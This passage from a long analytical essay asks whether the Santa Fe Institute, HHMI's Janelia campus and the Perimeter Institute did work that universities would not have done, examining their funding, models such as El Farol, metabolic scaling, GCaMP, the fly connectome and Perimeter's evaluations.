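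The institute does all this for little money. Sabloff (2014), then its president, put the annual budget at $10 million, though the institute's tax filing for that year lists expenses of $12.2 million. Expenses reached $17 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*. That is about 1/400 of Bell Labs' annual spending in the early 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

The source of the money has changed too. The federal government supplied about half of the institute's $5 million budget in 1995. In 2024 the institute spent only $803,341 of federal money, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 366632*. That was about 5 percent of its expenses. It now depends on large gifts that arrive irregularly. Its revenue was $9.2 million in 2023, well below its expenses, and $51.8 million in 2024.

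### A recognized field that is not a discipline

The institute's best-supported achievement was giving complexity research a name and a community. Li Vigni's *Complexity sciences* reports that the number of complexity institutes grew from a couple in 1980 to more than ten in 1994 and about sixty in 2010. Several of their founders had been external professors at Santa Fe or had followed its publications. The design was easy to copy because a new institute needed little more than offices, computers and a budget for visitors.

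But Santa Fe does not deserve credit for all sixty. Li Vigni found that researchers at some centres, including a Max Planck institute in Dresden, did not refer to Santa Fe, because physicists had used the term complexity since the 1970s. He attributes the doubling in the number of institutes between 2001 and 2005 mainly to the success of network theory. Wolfram was already planning his own complex systems institute, and opened one at the University of Illinois in 1986. Some version of the field would probably have appeared without Santa Fe, perhaps later and under several names.

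Li Vigni calls complexity a "platform", on which people from different specialties share tools and meeting places while keeping their original professional identities. It did not become a discipline like chemistry, with its own departments and a steady supply of jobs, and few universities offer a doctorate in it.

Sabloff makes the larger claim that the institute's scientists made "foundational contributions" to network theory, evolutionary computation, computational immunology and several other fields. He was writing a newspaper column for the institute's thirtieth anniversary, and his list includes work that its members did elsewhere. John Holland, for instance, invented genetic algorithms, programs that improve a set of candidate solutions by mixing and mutating the best ones. He published his main book on them in 1975, nine years before the institute existed.

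### The El Farol bar

W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist, led the program that Citicorp funded. In 1994 he published one of the institute's best-known models, which he based on a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. In the model, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

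At El Farol, no forecast can be correct if everybody shares it. If everyone expects a quiet night, all 100 people go and the bar is packed. If everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes and the bar is empty. The problem therefore doesn't fit economists' usual assumption that people reason their way to the correct forecast.

Arthur gave each simulated person several simple rules for predicting attendance. Suppose attendance over the last three weeks was 50, 74 and 53. Someone who expects the same figure as last week predicts 53 and goes, while someone who uses the figure from two weeks ago predicts 74 and stays home. After each evening, people check all their rules against the actual attendance, and the next week they follow whichever rule has been most accurate.

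In the simulation, attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes Arthur's explanation that no popular forecast can stay accurate. If 70 percent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people, only about 30 people would come. Those rules would lose credibility, the ones that had predicted about 30 would gain it, and more people would start going again. The mix of beliefs in the population stays roughly balanced even though individuals keep changing theirs.

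The average of 60 is not very impressive, because attendance would also average 60 if everybody went with a probability of 60 percent, as the standard theory recommends for a single evening. Attendance on a typical evening would then be about five people above or below 60. The average also varies from one run of the simulation to another, according to a review of such models, *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013). The more interesting questions are how large the swings around the average are, and whether people who learn do better than people who choose at random.

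Physicists took up that question, and in 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned El Farol into the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. *Shedding light on El Farol* later showed that the mathematical results for the Minority Game also apply to El Farol. Researchers have used both as simple models of markets, where it can pay to do the opposite of the crowd, though *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, cautions that some of the assumptions about behaviour may not suit real markets. New versions are still appearing, such as *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026).

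El Farol is a good model because it isolates one problem clearly and gave others something to build on, though it is neither a measurement of how people choose bars nor a law. Arthur could perhaps have written it at Stanford, but the institute paid for his economics program and surrounded him with physicists and computer scientists. Statistical physicists became some of the model's keenest users.

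### Horgan's critique and the replies

In the institute's early years, many of its scientists hoped to go beyond models and find general principles. Holland said in a lecture that economies, immune systems and embryos shared such principles, and that finding them would help solve problems as different as AIDS and trade balances.

The journalist John Horgan attacked this hope in Scientific American in June 1995. He thought complexity researchers were wrong to conclude that simple rules must lie behind the complicated patterns in the world just because simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer. A pattern in nature may resemble a simulation by accident. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped to found the institute, called this mistake the "reminiscence syndrome". The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called the attempt to create lifelike behaviour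 in computers, known as artificial life, "basically a fact-free science".

Horgan also reviewed the leading candidates for a general theory. One was the "edge of chaos", the idea that systems process information best in a narrow zone between order and randomness. Two researchers at the institute, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, tested this with cellular automata, and their results did not support it. Another candidate was Per Bak's self-organized criticality. Bak argued that a growing sandpile organizes itself into a state where small avalanches are common and large ones rare, in a fixed mathematical proportion called a power law, and that earthquakes and stock markets do the same. Physicists in Chicago built a sandpile that behaved differently. Even where the power law fits, it may explain little, since unrelated things can follow the same distribution without sharing a cause, as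 many do with the bell curve.

One of his arguments went too far. He cited a paper in Science by Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can prove a computer model of a natural system true, because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That is correct, but it applies equally to weather models, and people trust their forecasts because they can check them against the weather. A better complaint against the Santa Fe models was that few made predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

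Horgan's own article includes some of the replies. Arthur blamed journalists for 90 percent of the exaggeration. Bak said that other sandpile experiments supported him. Mitchell gave up the goal of a unified theory, saying she did not know what it would mean, and Gell-Mann denied that complexity required any new force of nature. Several of the sharpest critics were affiliated with the institute, so it evidently tolerated disagreement well.

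The institute's leaders responded to Horgan's article mainly by changing policy. According to Li Vigni, they officially abandoned the search for a general theory and turned to narrower theories that might still apply across several fields. In 1996 the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg became president, and the institute began to favour postdoctoral applicants who planned experiments or data collection elsewhere. Horgan probably sped up this change, although his interviews show that doubts were already common inside the institute.

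### Does metabolism follow a 3/4 power law?

The best candidate for a general law came in 1997, two years after Horgan's article. Geoffrey West, a physicist at Los Alamos, and James Brown and Brian Enquist, ecologists at the University of New Mexico, published an explanation of how an animal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses per unit of time, depends on its size. West had met Brown and Enquist through the institute.

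If heat loss through the skin set an animal's metabolic rate, the rate would grow in proportion to surface area, or body mass to the power 2/3. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found a power closer to 3/4. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another would use 1,000 times as much energy under the 3/4 rule, compared with about 460 times as much under the 2/3 rule.

West, Brown and Enquist derived the 3/4 from the shape of the blood vessels. They assumed that the aorta divides again and again, into $n$ branches each time, until it ends in $N_c$ capillaries, and that a capillary is the same size in a mouse and an elephant. The argument then has four steps:

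- The vessels must reach every part of the body. Each branch serves $1/n$ of the volume that its parent served, and volume grows as the cube of length, so each branch is shorter than its parent by a factor of $n^{1/3}$.
- The heart wastes least energy if the branches together have the same cross-section as their parent, since the pulse then passes the junction without being reflected. Total cross-section is therefore the same at every level.
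- Each level holds $n^{1/3}$ times as much blood as the level below it, because its vessels are longer. From the capillaries up to the aorta, these factors multiply to $N_c^{1/3}$. The largest vessels dominate the total, so blood volume grows as $N_c \times N_c^{1/3} = N_c^{4/3}$.
- Blood volume is proportional to body mass $M$, and metabolic rate $B$ is proportional to the number of capillaries. Hence

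$$M \propto N_c^{4/3}, \qquad B \propto N_c \propto M^{3/4}.$$

In other words, a large animal needs so much blood to fill its long pipes that it has fewer capillaries per gram.

Critics questioned both the data and the derivation. In 2001 Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz reanalysed the measurements, found little reason to prefer an exponent of 3/4 to 2/3 for birds and smaller mammals, and judged the existing derivations of 3/4 unconvincing. Craig White and Roger Seymour reported in 2003 that mammals fitted 2/3 once they corrected for body temperature and left out groups such as ruminants, whose digestion raises their resting metabolism. Van Savage, West, Brown and others answered in 2004 that small species dominate the data. When they averaged species of similar size before fitting the exponent, they got a figure close to 3/4.

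Later work suggests why the two sides disagreed. In 2010, Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues showed that the relation for mammals is not a single power law, because metabolic rate rises more steeply with mass among large mammals than among small ones. A researcher who samples mostly small mammals will therefore find a lower power. Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana had meanwhile found that the theory's second step fails in the smallest vessels, where friction matters more than the pulse. As a result, the model gives exactly 3/4 only for an infinitely large animal, and about 0.81 for mammals of realistic sizes.

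This theory avoids most of Horgan's complaints. It proposes a mechanism and predicts a number that biologists have measured in hundreds of species, so critics could show where it went wrong. It remains an influential hypothesis about why size affects metabolism, but it is not an established law. Even a perfect version would be a law about branching networks rather than about complex systems in general.

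### What visitors leave undone

The scaling work shows the visitor design at its best. A physicist who could handle the fluid mechanics met ecologists who knew which biological pattern needed explaining, and none of them had to leave a job to try working together. A university could have arranged the same meeting, but its departments would have had little reason to. The institute can try many such combinations because it loses only a couple of weeks when a workshop fails.

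Work that needs the same people for years is much harder to organize with visitors. The founders planned permanent research networks on subjects such as immunology and the structure of proteins, but Pines admitted that these never took hold. Testing is another weakness, since visitors can bring data but someone elsewhere has to run the experiments. The visitor design is only partly responsible for these problems, because the institute also lacked money and had promised the city not to build laboratories. A resident institute for pure theory, such as the Perimeter Institute, also depends on experimenters elsewhere.

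A large pool of visitors also doesn't guarantee variety. Li Vigni counted the backgrounds of 26 students and researchers in 2001, and 19 came from physics, computer science or mathematics. After one workshop, the archaeologist George Gumerman complained to Gell-Mann about the assumption that archaeologists would improve by learning about complexity from the institute's experts. He wanted to know whether the experts were also interested in what archaeologists meant by "complexity".

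The design also depends on other employers. An external professor with a secure university job can safely spend a few weeks on a risky idea, and the university pays most of the cost. Younger researchers who spend several years at a complexity institute take a bigger risk, because when they apply for a permanent job, they may have to persuade a physics department that their work on social networks contains enough physics.

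## Has Janelia done work that universities would not have done?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) spent about $500 million to build Janelia, which opened in 2006. Its founding director, the fly geneticist Gerald Rubin, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* that his greatest fear was someone saying in twenty years that HHMI had built another Salk Institute. He admired the Salk, an independent biology institute in California, but HHMI already funded scientists there. He wanted Janelia to do work that HHMI could not get by funding people elsewhere.

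### What the founders copied

Rubin said with a laugh that he could name the person he had stolen each idea from. His two main models were Bell Labs and the Medical Research Council (MRC) Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England.

According to Janelia's *Models of Inspiration*, the Cambridge laboratory had at most 250 scientists and support staff, yet its scientists won Nobel Prizes on eight occasions for discoveries made between 1950 and 1980. They worked out the structure of DNA, determined the three-dimensional structure of a protein and developed methods for reading DNA sequences. They also developed a way to make monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody, in quantity.

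The laboratory was funded differently from a university department. Pelham, then its director, explained in *Building for the future* (2013) that the MRC supplied more than 80 percent of the funding in five-year blocks and reviewed the laboratory as a whole. Group leaders had no rigid budgets of their own and shared most of the equipment, so they all gained when a colleague did well. Senior scientists could also influence what their juniors worked on. In the mid-1980s Fred Sanger, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on proteins, suggested that the young Greg Winter apply his protein-engineering methods to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter went on to alter mouse antibodies so that doctors could use them as drugs in people.

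Rubin had been a doctoral student in Cambridge in the early 1970s. In an interview with Cagan (2016), *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research*, he remembered Nobel laureates doing experiments eight hours a day, five days a week. He said he never saw that in the United States.

Rubin listed features that Cambridge and Bell Labs shared: small groups, leaders who still did experiments, internal funding, excellent shared support, limited tenure and a culture that rewarded cooperation. But the list may reflect survivorship bias, because both laboratories were famous successes and the three other institutes that HHMI's planners studied were also well regarded. Some of Cambridge's achievements were also the work of people who were already outstanding when the laboratory moved into its own building in 1962. Sanger had won his first Nobel Prize by then, and three of his colleagues won theirs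 later that year for earlier work.

Unlike the MRC laboratory in Cambridge, Janelia did not grant tenure. Its planners found precedents for this at the other three institutes. At the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, for example, nearly every group leader leaves after nine years, however good their work. People there believe that a common end date makes groups compete less, since nobody can win a permanent place at a colleague's expense.

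### Groups of six

Rubin limited each Janelia group to six people because he thought a person can have meaningful contact with only about 20 others. He attributed this limit to sociological research but did not name any. It is in the same range as the breakpoints that Kenna and Berche's model gave for British research groups. Someone in a group of six has five groupmates and room for about fifteen contacts in other laboratories, while someone in a group of 20 has almost no attention left for anyone outside it.

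A small group also lets its leader keep doing experiments. Rubin had suspected that most science professors who ran a laboratory no longer had time for experiments, and an HHMI survey of its own university investigators confirmed this. Janelia's group leaders do no teaching and may not apply for outside grants. In 2007 each had a renewable five-year appointment and received about $1 million a year for research. More recently Janelia has offered appointments of up to ten years, with a review after five.

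These rules depend on each other. The small groups rely on Janelia's shared expert staff to run the electron microscopes, breed genetically altered mice and write software. Because leaders have no outside grants, they have no reason to build large groups to do grant-funded work. The drawback is that everyone at Janelia depends entirely on HHMI.

Rubin also had a theory about why universities neglected tool-builders. He told Cagan that physics departments would not hire someone who wanted to build a new optical microscope, because they considered optics old physics and preferred string theorists, and that biologists cared about the hypothesis and took little interest in the instrument. If he was right, an institute could hire good people whom universities did not want and do work that would otherwise not happen. He did not think most researchers should work this way, and guessed that Janelia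 might suit 5 percent of scientists.

### Sixty investigators or one campus

In a 2019 eLife article, Rubin and O'Shea reviewed Janelia's first twelve years. More than 350 scientists worked there. The 41 laboratories had 190 people, fewer than five each on average, and the other scientists worked in shared facilities and project teams. Janelia received just under 15 percent of HHMI's annual operating budget.

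Janelia cost roughly as much as the 60 extra investigators that HHMI had considered funding instead. In 2007 HHMI spent $470 million on just over 300 investigators, or about $1.5 million each. Janelia's budget that year was $80 million, enough for about 50 more investigators, and Rubin thought the money for the buildings could have supported another dozen.

Rubin and O'Shea did not try to compare Janelia with what those investigators might have done. They thought the importance of Janelia's tools would not be clear for another decade, and that even then the tools would be hard to weigh against ordinary academic work. They still called Janelia highly successful from HHMI's point of view. Rubin was Janelia's executive director and O'Shea was president of HHMI, so they were judging an institute they ran, in a journal HHMI had helped to found. Their statements about what went wrong deserve more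 trust than their overall verdict, because they had little reason to invent problems.

### Why small groups could not finish their tools

Janelia's founders assumed that tools such as instruments and chemicals would improve faster if their inventors worked beside the people who needed them. Rubin and O'Shea report that the founders were right, but that small laboratories often could not scale up the work.

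Suppose a group of six makes a protein that lights up when a neuron fires. The group can publish a paper once the protein works in one kind of cell for the person who made it, but a thousand other laboratories need something more reliable. Making it reliable means producing many altered versions, testing them all in the same way, trying the best ones in flies, fish and mice, and writing instructions that a stranger can follow. This takes years of repetitive, careful engineering. A small group has no room for people who are good at that, and a young researcher who did the work would have few papers to show the next employer.

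Janelia's solution was the project team, a group of dedicated staff who turn a laboratory's first demonstration of a tool or dataset into a product that others can use. A project scientist runs the team, with advice from group leaders and senior managers. Almost all its members are career scientists, not students or postdoctoral researchers, so they do not need a personal discovery to get their next job. Janelia dates the first teams to 2008. Participants in 2004 workshops had imagined projects of up to 100 people lasting up to ten years, but the teams turned out smaller. At one stage, five projects shared a staff of about 60.

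Project teams changed Janelia's character. Rubin and O'Shea credit these teams, which have a manager and a defined product, with disproportionate impact, even though Janelia's *Our Model* favors "free-flowing and self-assembling collaborative teams" over projects directed from above.

The other problem was that people slowly returned to ordinary academic habits. Unless managers resisted, people increasingly protected programs that were already successful, built up individual records, and took fewer risks together. Rubin and O'Shea argue that this happened because almost everyone at Janelia will eventually need a job elsewhere, where employers look at a person's position in the list of authors. A group leader who spends a year on a colleague's problem helps Janelia but may hurt their own prospects. Janelia tried to offset this by rewarding collaboration in hiring and reviews and by giving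 departing leaders money to restart elsewhere.

The larger remedy was to replace the research areas themselves. Under the 2019 plan, each area would last 15 years, and Janelia would eventually run three at once and replace one every five years. Rubin and O'Shea hoped that a new area full of people who needed one another would bring back a start-up atmosphere. They wanted to set the end date in advance because, they argued, nobody can predict when Janelia's work on a subject will stop being worthwhile, or even recognize that moment when it comes.

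### GCaMP, a better version of an existing sensor

One project team works on GCaMP, a protein that makes neural activity visible. When a neuron fires, calcium rushes into it. GCaMP consists of a fluorescent protein joined to a part that binds calcium, and the binding changes the protein's shape so that it glows more brightly. Researchers put the gene for GCaMP into an animal's neurons and watch through a microscope as the cells brighten and dim. They can follow thousands of cells at once, whereas an electrode records only the few nearest its tip.

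By 2019 other researchers had cited Janelia's three main GCaMP papers more than 3,600 times. Addgene, a non-profit that stores DNA and mails it to laboratories, had sent out more than 4,800 copies of Janelia's GCaMP genes. These counts show that many biologists wanted the sensors, but not whether developing them depended on Janelia.

Neuroscientists would almost certainly have had calcium sensors like GCaMP without Janelia. Junichi Nakai and colleagues in Japan published the first GCaMP in 2001, five years before Janelia's campus opened. Other groups were improving calcium sensors at the same time as Janelia's team, including Robert Campbell's at the University of Alberta, which published a set in several colours in 2011.

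But they would probably have waited longer for good ones. The early versions gave too weak a signal for many experiments in living animals, and they improved largely through making and testing one variant after another, which universities do little to reward. GCaMP therefore passes the deletion test for its engineering and distribution, where Janelia's design differed most from a university's, but not for its invention.

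The same is probably true of some of Janelia's other tools. By 2019, its staff had sent fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and 1,500 laboratories had received its fly strains, which let a researcher switch on a chosen gene in particular cells. A single university group could have invented any one of these tools, but it would have had trouble supplying so many other laboratories.

### The Nobel Prize was mostly for earlier work

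Janelia lists "One Nobel Prize winner" first among the numbers in one of its flyers. The winner is Eric Betzig, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize for a way of seeing details that an ordinary light microscope blurs together.

Light from a single glowing molecule spreads into a spot at least about 200 nanometres wide, so the images of molecules closer together than that merge. Betzig's method makes only a few scattered molecules glow at a time. Their blurred spots don't overlap, so a computer can locate the centre of each one to within a small fraction of its width. The microscope then switches those molecules off, lights up a few others and repeats the process thousands of times. Plotting all the centres together gives a sharp picture.

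Betzig published the underlying idea in 1995, around the time he left Bell Labs, and then spent several years in his father's machine-tool business. In 2005, before Janelia opened, he and Harald Hess, a friend from Bell Labs, built the first working microscope in Hess's living room in California, using newly available proteins that light can switch on. Janelia's own account, *Our Model*, gives broadly the same history, quoting Betzig as saying that he and Hess had found the "missing link" for an idea he had pitched ten years earlier.

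The discovery therefore did not depend on Janelia. Janelia deserves credit for hiring Betzig, who had been out of academic science for years, and for giving him and Hess somewhere to develop their instruments. By 2019 companies were selling or preparing to sell four microscopes from Janelia. The unusual appointment worked out well, but Betzig won the prize for different work.

### Who mapped the fly's brain?

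Janelia's most famous project is the fruit fly connectome, a map of every neuron in the fly's brain and all the connections between them. Rubin had seen an early attempt at a connectome in Cambridge. When he arrived there in 1971, the laboratory had bought a giant computer to map the roughly 300 neurons of a tiny worm. He recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the staff took about two years to realize the computer was not powerful enough. They then traced the neurons by hand, with coloured markers on photographic prints.

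A fly's brain has about 130,000 neurons, far too many to tell apart with coloured markers. Researchers instead cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software joins the images, fills in the small gaps between blocks of tissue, and follows each neuron from one slice to the next.

Janelia started mapping the fly brain early. HHMI's *What's in a Brain?* describes an effort by eight Janelia laboratories and two visiting scientists, with $1.8 million for the first 18 months. A group led by Davi Bock, then at Janelia, later photographed the entire brain of a female fly. In Technology Networks' *Unlocking the Secrets of Brain Organization in the Fruit Fly*, Bock said the work needed more than 20 people and called it "an only-at-Janelia kind of project". He was hardly neutral, but a map of this kind is awkward to propose in a three-year grant application,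 because it tests no hypothesis and isn't useful until it is nearly finished.

The complete map, however, came from a consortium led by two Princeton professors, Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung. In 2024 the consortium published the wiring of the whole brain, which it had traced in the images that Bock's group made at Janelia. Journalists have credited different people for the map. TPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) links it to Janelia, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* names the Princeton consortium. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) names Bock, who has moved to the University of Vermont, and a team of international scientists. The Princeton group would probably have had to wait for images of that quality if Janelia had not made them, but Janelia would not have had that map without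 the group's work.

More recent maps depended less on Janelia. On June 8, 2026, a team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories published the wiring of a fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. University scientists did this work with money from ordinary funders, including the US government. Three months later, in September, Janelia and Google announced a similar map for a male fly, and both said that neither could have made it without the other. The male map is still valuable because biologists can now compare the sexes.

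Rubin and O'Shea wrote in 2019 that if Janelia succeeded in an area, other funders would move in and universities could take over the work. This is roughly what happened with the fly maps. Janelia probably brought the first complete brain map forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. By 2026 it was one of several places that could make one.

### Fifteen years became seven and four

In June 2026 Rubin used a similar test to justify closing two of Janelia's own programs. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, begun in 2019, studied how the brain makes thought possible, and 4D Cellular Physiology, begun in 2022, studied how cells in organs and tissues work together. Janelia had planned to support each for about 15 years. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reported that both would close and that six to eight rodent laboratories would have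 to wind down. The laboratories' leaders have about three years to finish and find new positions, and each will get an additional $1 million to help with the move. Janelia offered some other groups the chance to change subject and stay.

The replacement is Danionella, a tiny fish that stays transparent all its life and lacks the top of its skull. Zebrafish, which neuroscientists already use, are transparent only as larvae. O'Shea told TPR that Janelia's scientists can already record from larval zebrafish, which have about 80,000 neurons, and should be able to scale up to an adult Danionella, which has about 650,000. They eventually want to watch the whole brain while the fish swims freely, which will require a microscope that can pick out single cells in a moving animal. Janelia expects the number of scientists working on the fish to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. A second new project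 will develop AI tools to help with the enormous amount of data.

Rubin called the people he was displacing "first-rate" but said that their programs did not meet Janelia's standard, because others would do the research if Janelia stopped. According to Hamilton, in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies*, he also admits that the fish research may fail. O'Shea said she would be ecstatic to understand one complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years.

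Scientists outside Janelia disagreed about the choice of fish. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, called it a bold move and thought Janelia had probably picked the right animal for the problem. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington objected to spending so much on a niche subject of uncertain value while other neuroscientists were short of money. The fish would be studied without Janelia, since laboratories at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego already work on it. But neither is likely to fill thousands of tanks, map every connection in the brain and also build a new kind of microscope, so the project's scale is a better argument for it than its subject.

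Two of the displaced scientists told McMurray that they felt betrayed, and asked her not to name them because they feared retaliation. One, a group leader in the neuroscience program, said that four or five years was long enough to set up difficult experiments but too short to turn them into papers that other employers would value. The group leader also worried about competing for university jobs without the early-career grants that other applicants would have. These two may not be representative, but Janelia's own rules support the complaint. It had told its recruits to take on slow, risky problems and barred them from applying for outside grants. Those rules make sense if the institute's support lasts, but put scientists at a disadvantage if they lose it early.

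The 15 years applied to research areas, not individual jobs. Janelia's *About Us* calls them a plan and says "roughly 15 years", and the group leaders had renewable five-year contracts. These terms contain no legal guarantee that Janelia could have broken. But Janelia used the plan to advertise itself, so scientists deciding whether to move their families and give up other offers could reasonably have taken it seriously.

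The closures also contradict Rubin and O'Shea's argument, made seven years earlier, that the end date should be set in advance because nobody can recognize the right moment to stop. In 2026 the leadership judged that the moment had come. It may well have been right, and continuing for another decade with work that universities would do anyway would have defeated Janelia's purpose. But HHMI was the only funder and could change the date by itself, so the 15-year term did not protect the scientists when HHMI's leaders changed their minds.

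HHMI already had a way to end a research area without ending support for the people in it. Under the 2019 plan, group leaders who completed two five-year appointments could compete for a "transfer ticket" to continue as HHMI investigators at another institution. Rubin and O'Shea valued this because it let Janelia judge a scientist's quality separately from whether to stay in that scientist's field. But a leader who had been at Janelia for four or five years in 2026 would still be short of ten years when the three-year wind-down ended.

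## Has the Perimeter Institute produced breakthroughs in physics?

No experiment has yet confirmed a new law of nature proposed at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Waterloo, Ontario, though its researchers helped to interpret the first image of a black hole and have done respected work on quantum theory. Its results are harder to assess than those of Janelia, which can count the laboratories that ask for its sensors, because Perimeter mostly produces theories, and physicists may wait decades to learn whether some of them are true.

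### A BlackBerry fortune spent on theory

Mike Lazaridis, who created the BlackBerry phone, founded Perimeter in 1999 and gave it C$100 million of his own money. In *Why PMs love to visit PI*, Dufour (2025) quotes Lazaridis's argument that a country blinded by urgent problems would invest in horses and carriages and miss the idea that replaces them.

The federal government has contributed since 2002. By 2016 Perimeter had received C$496 million, with 45 percent from private donors, 28 percent from the federal government and 26 percent from Ontario, according to KPMG's *The Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics Final Evaluation Report* (2016). Perimeter therefore depends less on one funder than Janelia does. It spent about C$25 million in the eight months to March 2025, just over half of it on research, according to its own figures.

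No university runs Perimeter. Its scientists do little teaching and don't have to apply for grants, though most are ineligible for many federal grants. They can apply for the main research grant only through a university post, and cannot spend it on postdoctoral researchers, according to *Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021) by ISED, the federal department that funds Perimeter.

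Those researchers are a large part of the institute, and they choose their own problems. In 2024/25 Perimeter had 27 research faculty, 20 associate faculty shared with universities, 70 postdoctoral researchers and 78 doctoral students, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report Supplement*. It took on 15 new postdoctoral researchers from 1,306 applicants. Unlike Santa Fe, Perimeter is a resident institute, but about 1,000 scientists visit each year.

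Perimeter works on nine areas, from cosmology to quantum matter. One is quantum foundations, the study of what quantum theory implies about reality. Most comparable institutes combine it with quantum information, which covers quantum computing and cryptography. Perimeter gave quantum foundations a separate group when many physicists thought the subject was a career dead end. Members of its Scientific Advisory Committee told KPMG that the decision had proved far-sighted.

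Lazaridis also set up the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) at the University of Waterloo in 2002, so that theorists would have experimentalists close by. The two institutes share several faculty members. But ISED found that even at IQC, 53 percent of the faculty were theorists and 41 percent were experimentalists.

### Three favourable evaluations

Perimeter's funding agreement required an independent evaluation, and Perimeter hired KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, to do it. KPMG interviewed eight of the nine members of the Scientific Advisory Committee, who are physicists from outside the institute. They rated the importance of Perimeter's research on a five-point scale, where 5 meant world-leading. The average was 4.7 when they rated their own fields and 4.3 when they rated all fields. They may have rated their own fields higher because they knew them better or because they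 thought more highly of them.

KPMG also surveyed Perimeter's researchers and trainees, but only 85 of 296 researchers and 81 of 386 trainees replied. Of those researchers, 94 percent said Perimeter supported cutting-edge work to a great extent or more, though most people who like where they work would say something similar.

A second evaluation, ISED's *Evaluation of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2017), followed within a year. The government managed it, but KPMG again did the work and took most of its evidence about scientific performance from its own earlier report. The seven new interviews were with three Perimeter managers, two board members and two officials from the department that funds the institute. Interviewees from Perimeter and the department thought that good research would continue without the institute, but in a fragmented way. This is an answer to the deletion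 test, but the people who gave it had an obvious interest in the result.

KPMG also tried to compare Perimeter's administrative costs with those of other institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It could not do so reliably, partly because some of a university theory group's costs may appear only in the university's budget.

The 2021 evaluation drew on broader evidence. ISED held 45 interviews about Perimeter and IQC together, surveyed 31 Perimeter faculty members and 81 of its students and postdoctoral researchers, and reviewed documents and performance data for both institutes. It found that Perimeter had contributed to major breakthroughs, but acknowledged that many interviewees helped run the institutes or benefited from them, which could bias the findings. ISED tried to reduce this bias by checking each finding against at least three other kinds of evidence.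 This works only if the other evidence is independent, but some of it came from surveys of the same institutes' researchers. For example, 71 percent of the faculty who replied, or about 22 people, said their own research had helped to solve a long-standing question.

ISED also had trouble crediting discoveries to its own funding, or sometimes even to Perimeter, because the institute has several funders and its researchers collaborate widely.

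### What a citation count can measure

The strongest numbers in the 2021 evaluation are about citations. About 4.7 percent of Perimeter's papers were among the most-cited 1 percent in the world, compared with 2.2 percent of all Canadian papers in physics and space science. Canada ranked first on this measure in 2019 and would have ranked fourth without Perimeter's papers.

These figures are good evidence that other physicists read Perimeter's work. But the ranking exercise removes Perimeter's papers as if nothing would have replaced them. If Perimeter had never existed, some of its scientists would have worked at the University of Toronto or McGill and published highly cited papers there. Others would have left Canada, which matters to the Canadian government but would have had much less effect on physics.

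Citations also cannot show that a theory is true. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, reported a small excess in their data that might have come from a new particle. Theorists published roughly 500 papers proposing explanations, and some of the earliest collected hundreds of citations. By August 2016, the teams had more data and the excess had disappeared.

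Perimeter's researchers had earned 521,445 citations by March 2025, up from 290,000 in 2020. One of the institute's annual targets is for papers that reach 500 citations. It missed this target in 2024/25, which it says was because the reporting year lasted only eight months. Such a target favours popular subjects, where more people can cite a paper. This is an odd incentive for an institute whose founder wanted it to look beyond what seems immediately promising.

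### The shadow of a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a network of radio telescopes that astronomers combine into one instrument nearly as wide as the Earth. In 2019 its members published an image of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that a black hole bends nearby light so strongly that a distant observer sees a dark shadow inside a bright ring. For a black hole of mass $M$ at distance $D$, the angular width of the shadow is about

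$$\theta = 2\sqrt{27}\,\frac{GM}{c^2 D},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. The formula is exact for a black hole that does not spin, and spin changes the answer by less than 10 percent.

Astronomers had already estimated the black hole's mass at about 6.2 billion times the Sun's from the motion of nearby stars, and about 3.5 billion times from the motion of gas. The formula predicts shadows about 38 and 21 microarcseconds wide for these masses. The ring in the image measured about 42 microarcseconds, which fits the larger mass because the ring should lie slightly outside the shadow. General relativity passed the test, but the test was fairly weak because the two mass estimates allowed quite different sizes.

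Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) credits Perimeter's researchers with mathematical models and important analysis software for the Event Horizon Telescope's image of a black hole. The telescope was a collaboration of 13 partners and more than 50 other institutions, so the image would probably have appeared at about the same time without Perimeter. Avery Broderick, who led Perimeter's contribution, was already modelling such images before he joined, and Perimeter gave him a group and time for a long project.

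Perimeter's software may have made more difference at CHIME, a Canadian radio telescope that detects fast radio bursts, brief flashes from far outside our galaxy. According to ISED, algorithms from Perimeter's theorists made the search 100 times faster. By the time of the evaluation, CHIME had found more than 1,000 bursts, while all other telescopes together had found 79. Much of that lead is also due to the telescope's design.

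### A theory tested down the road

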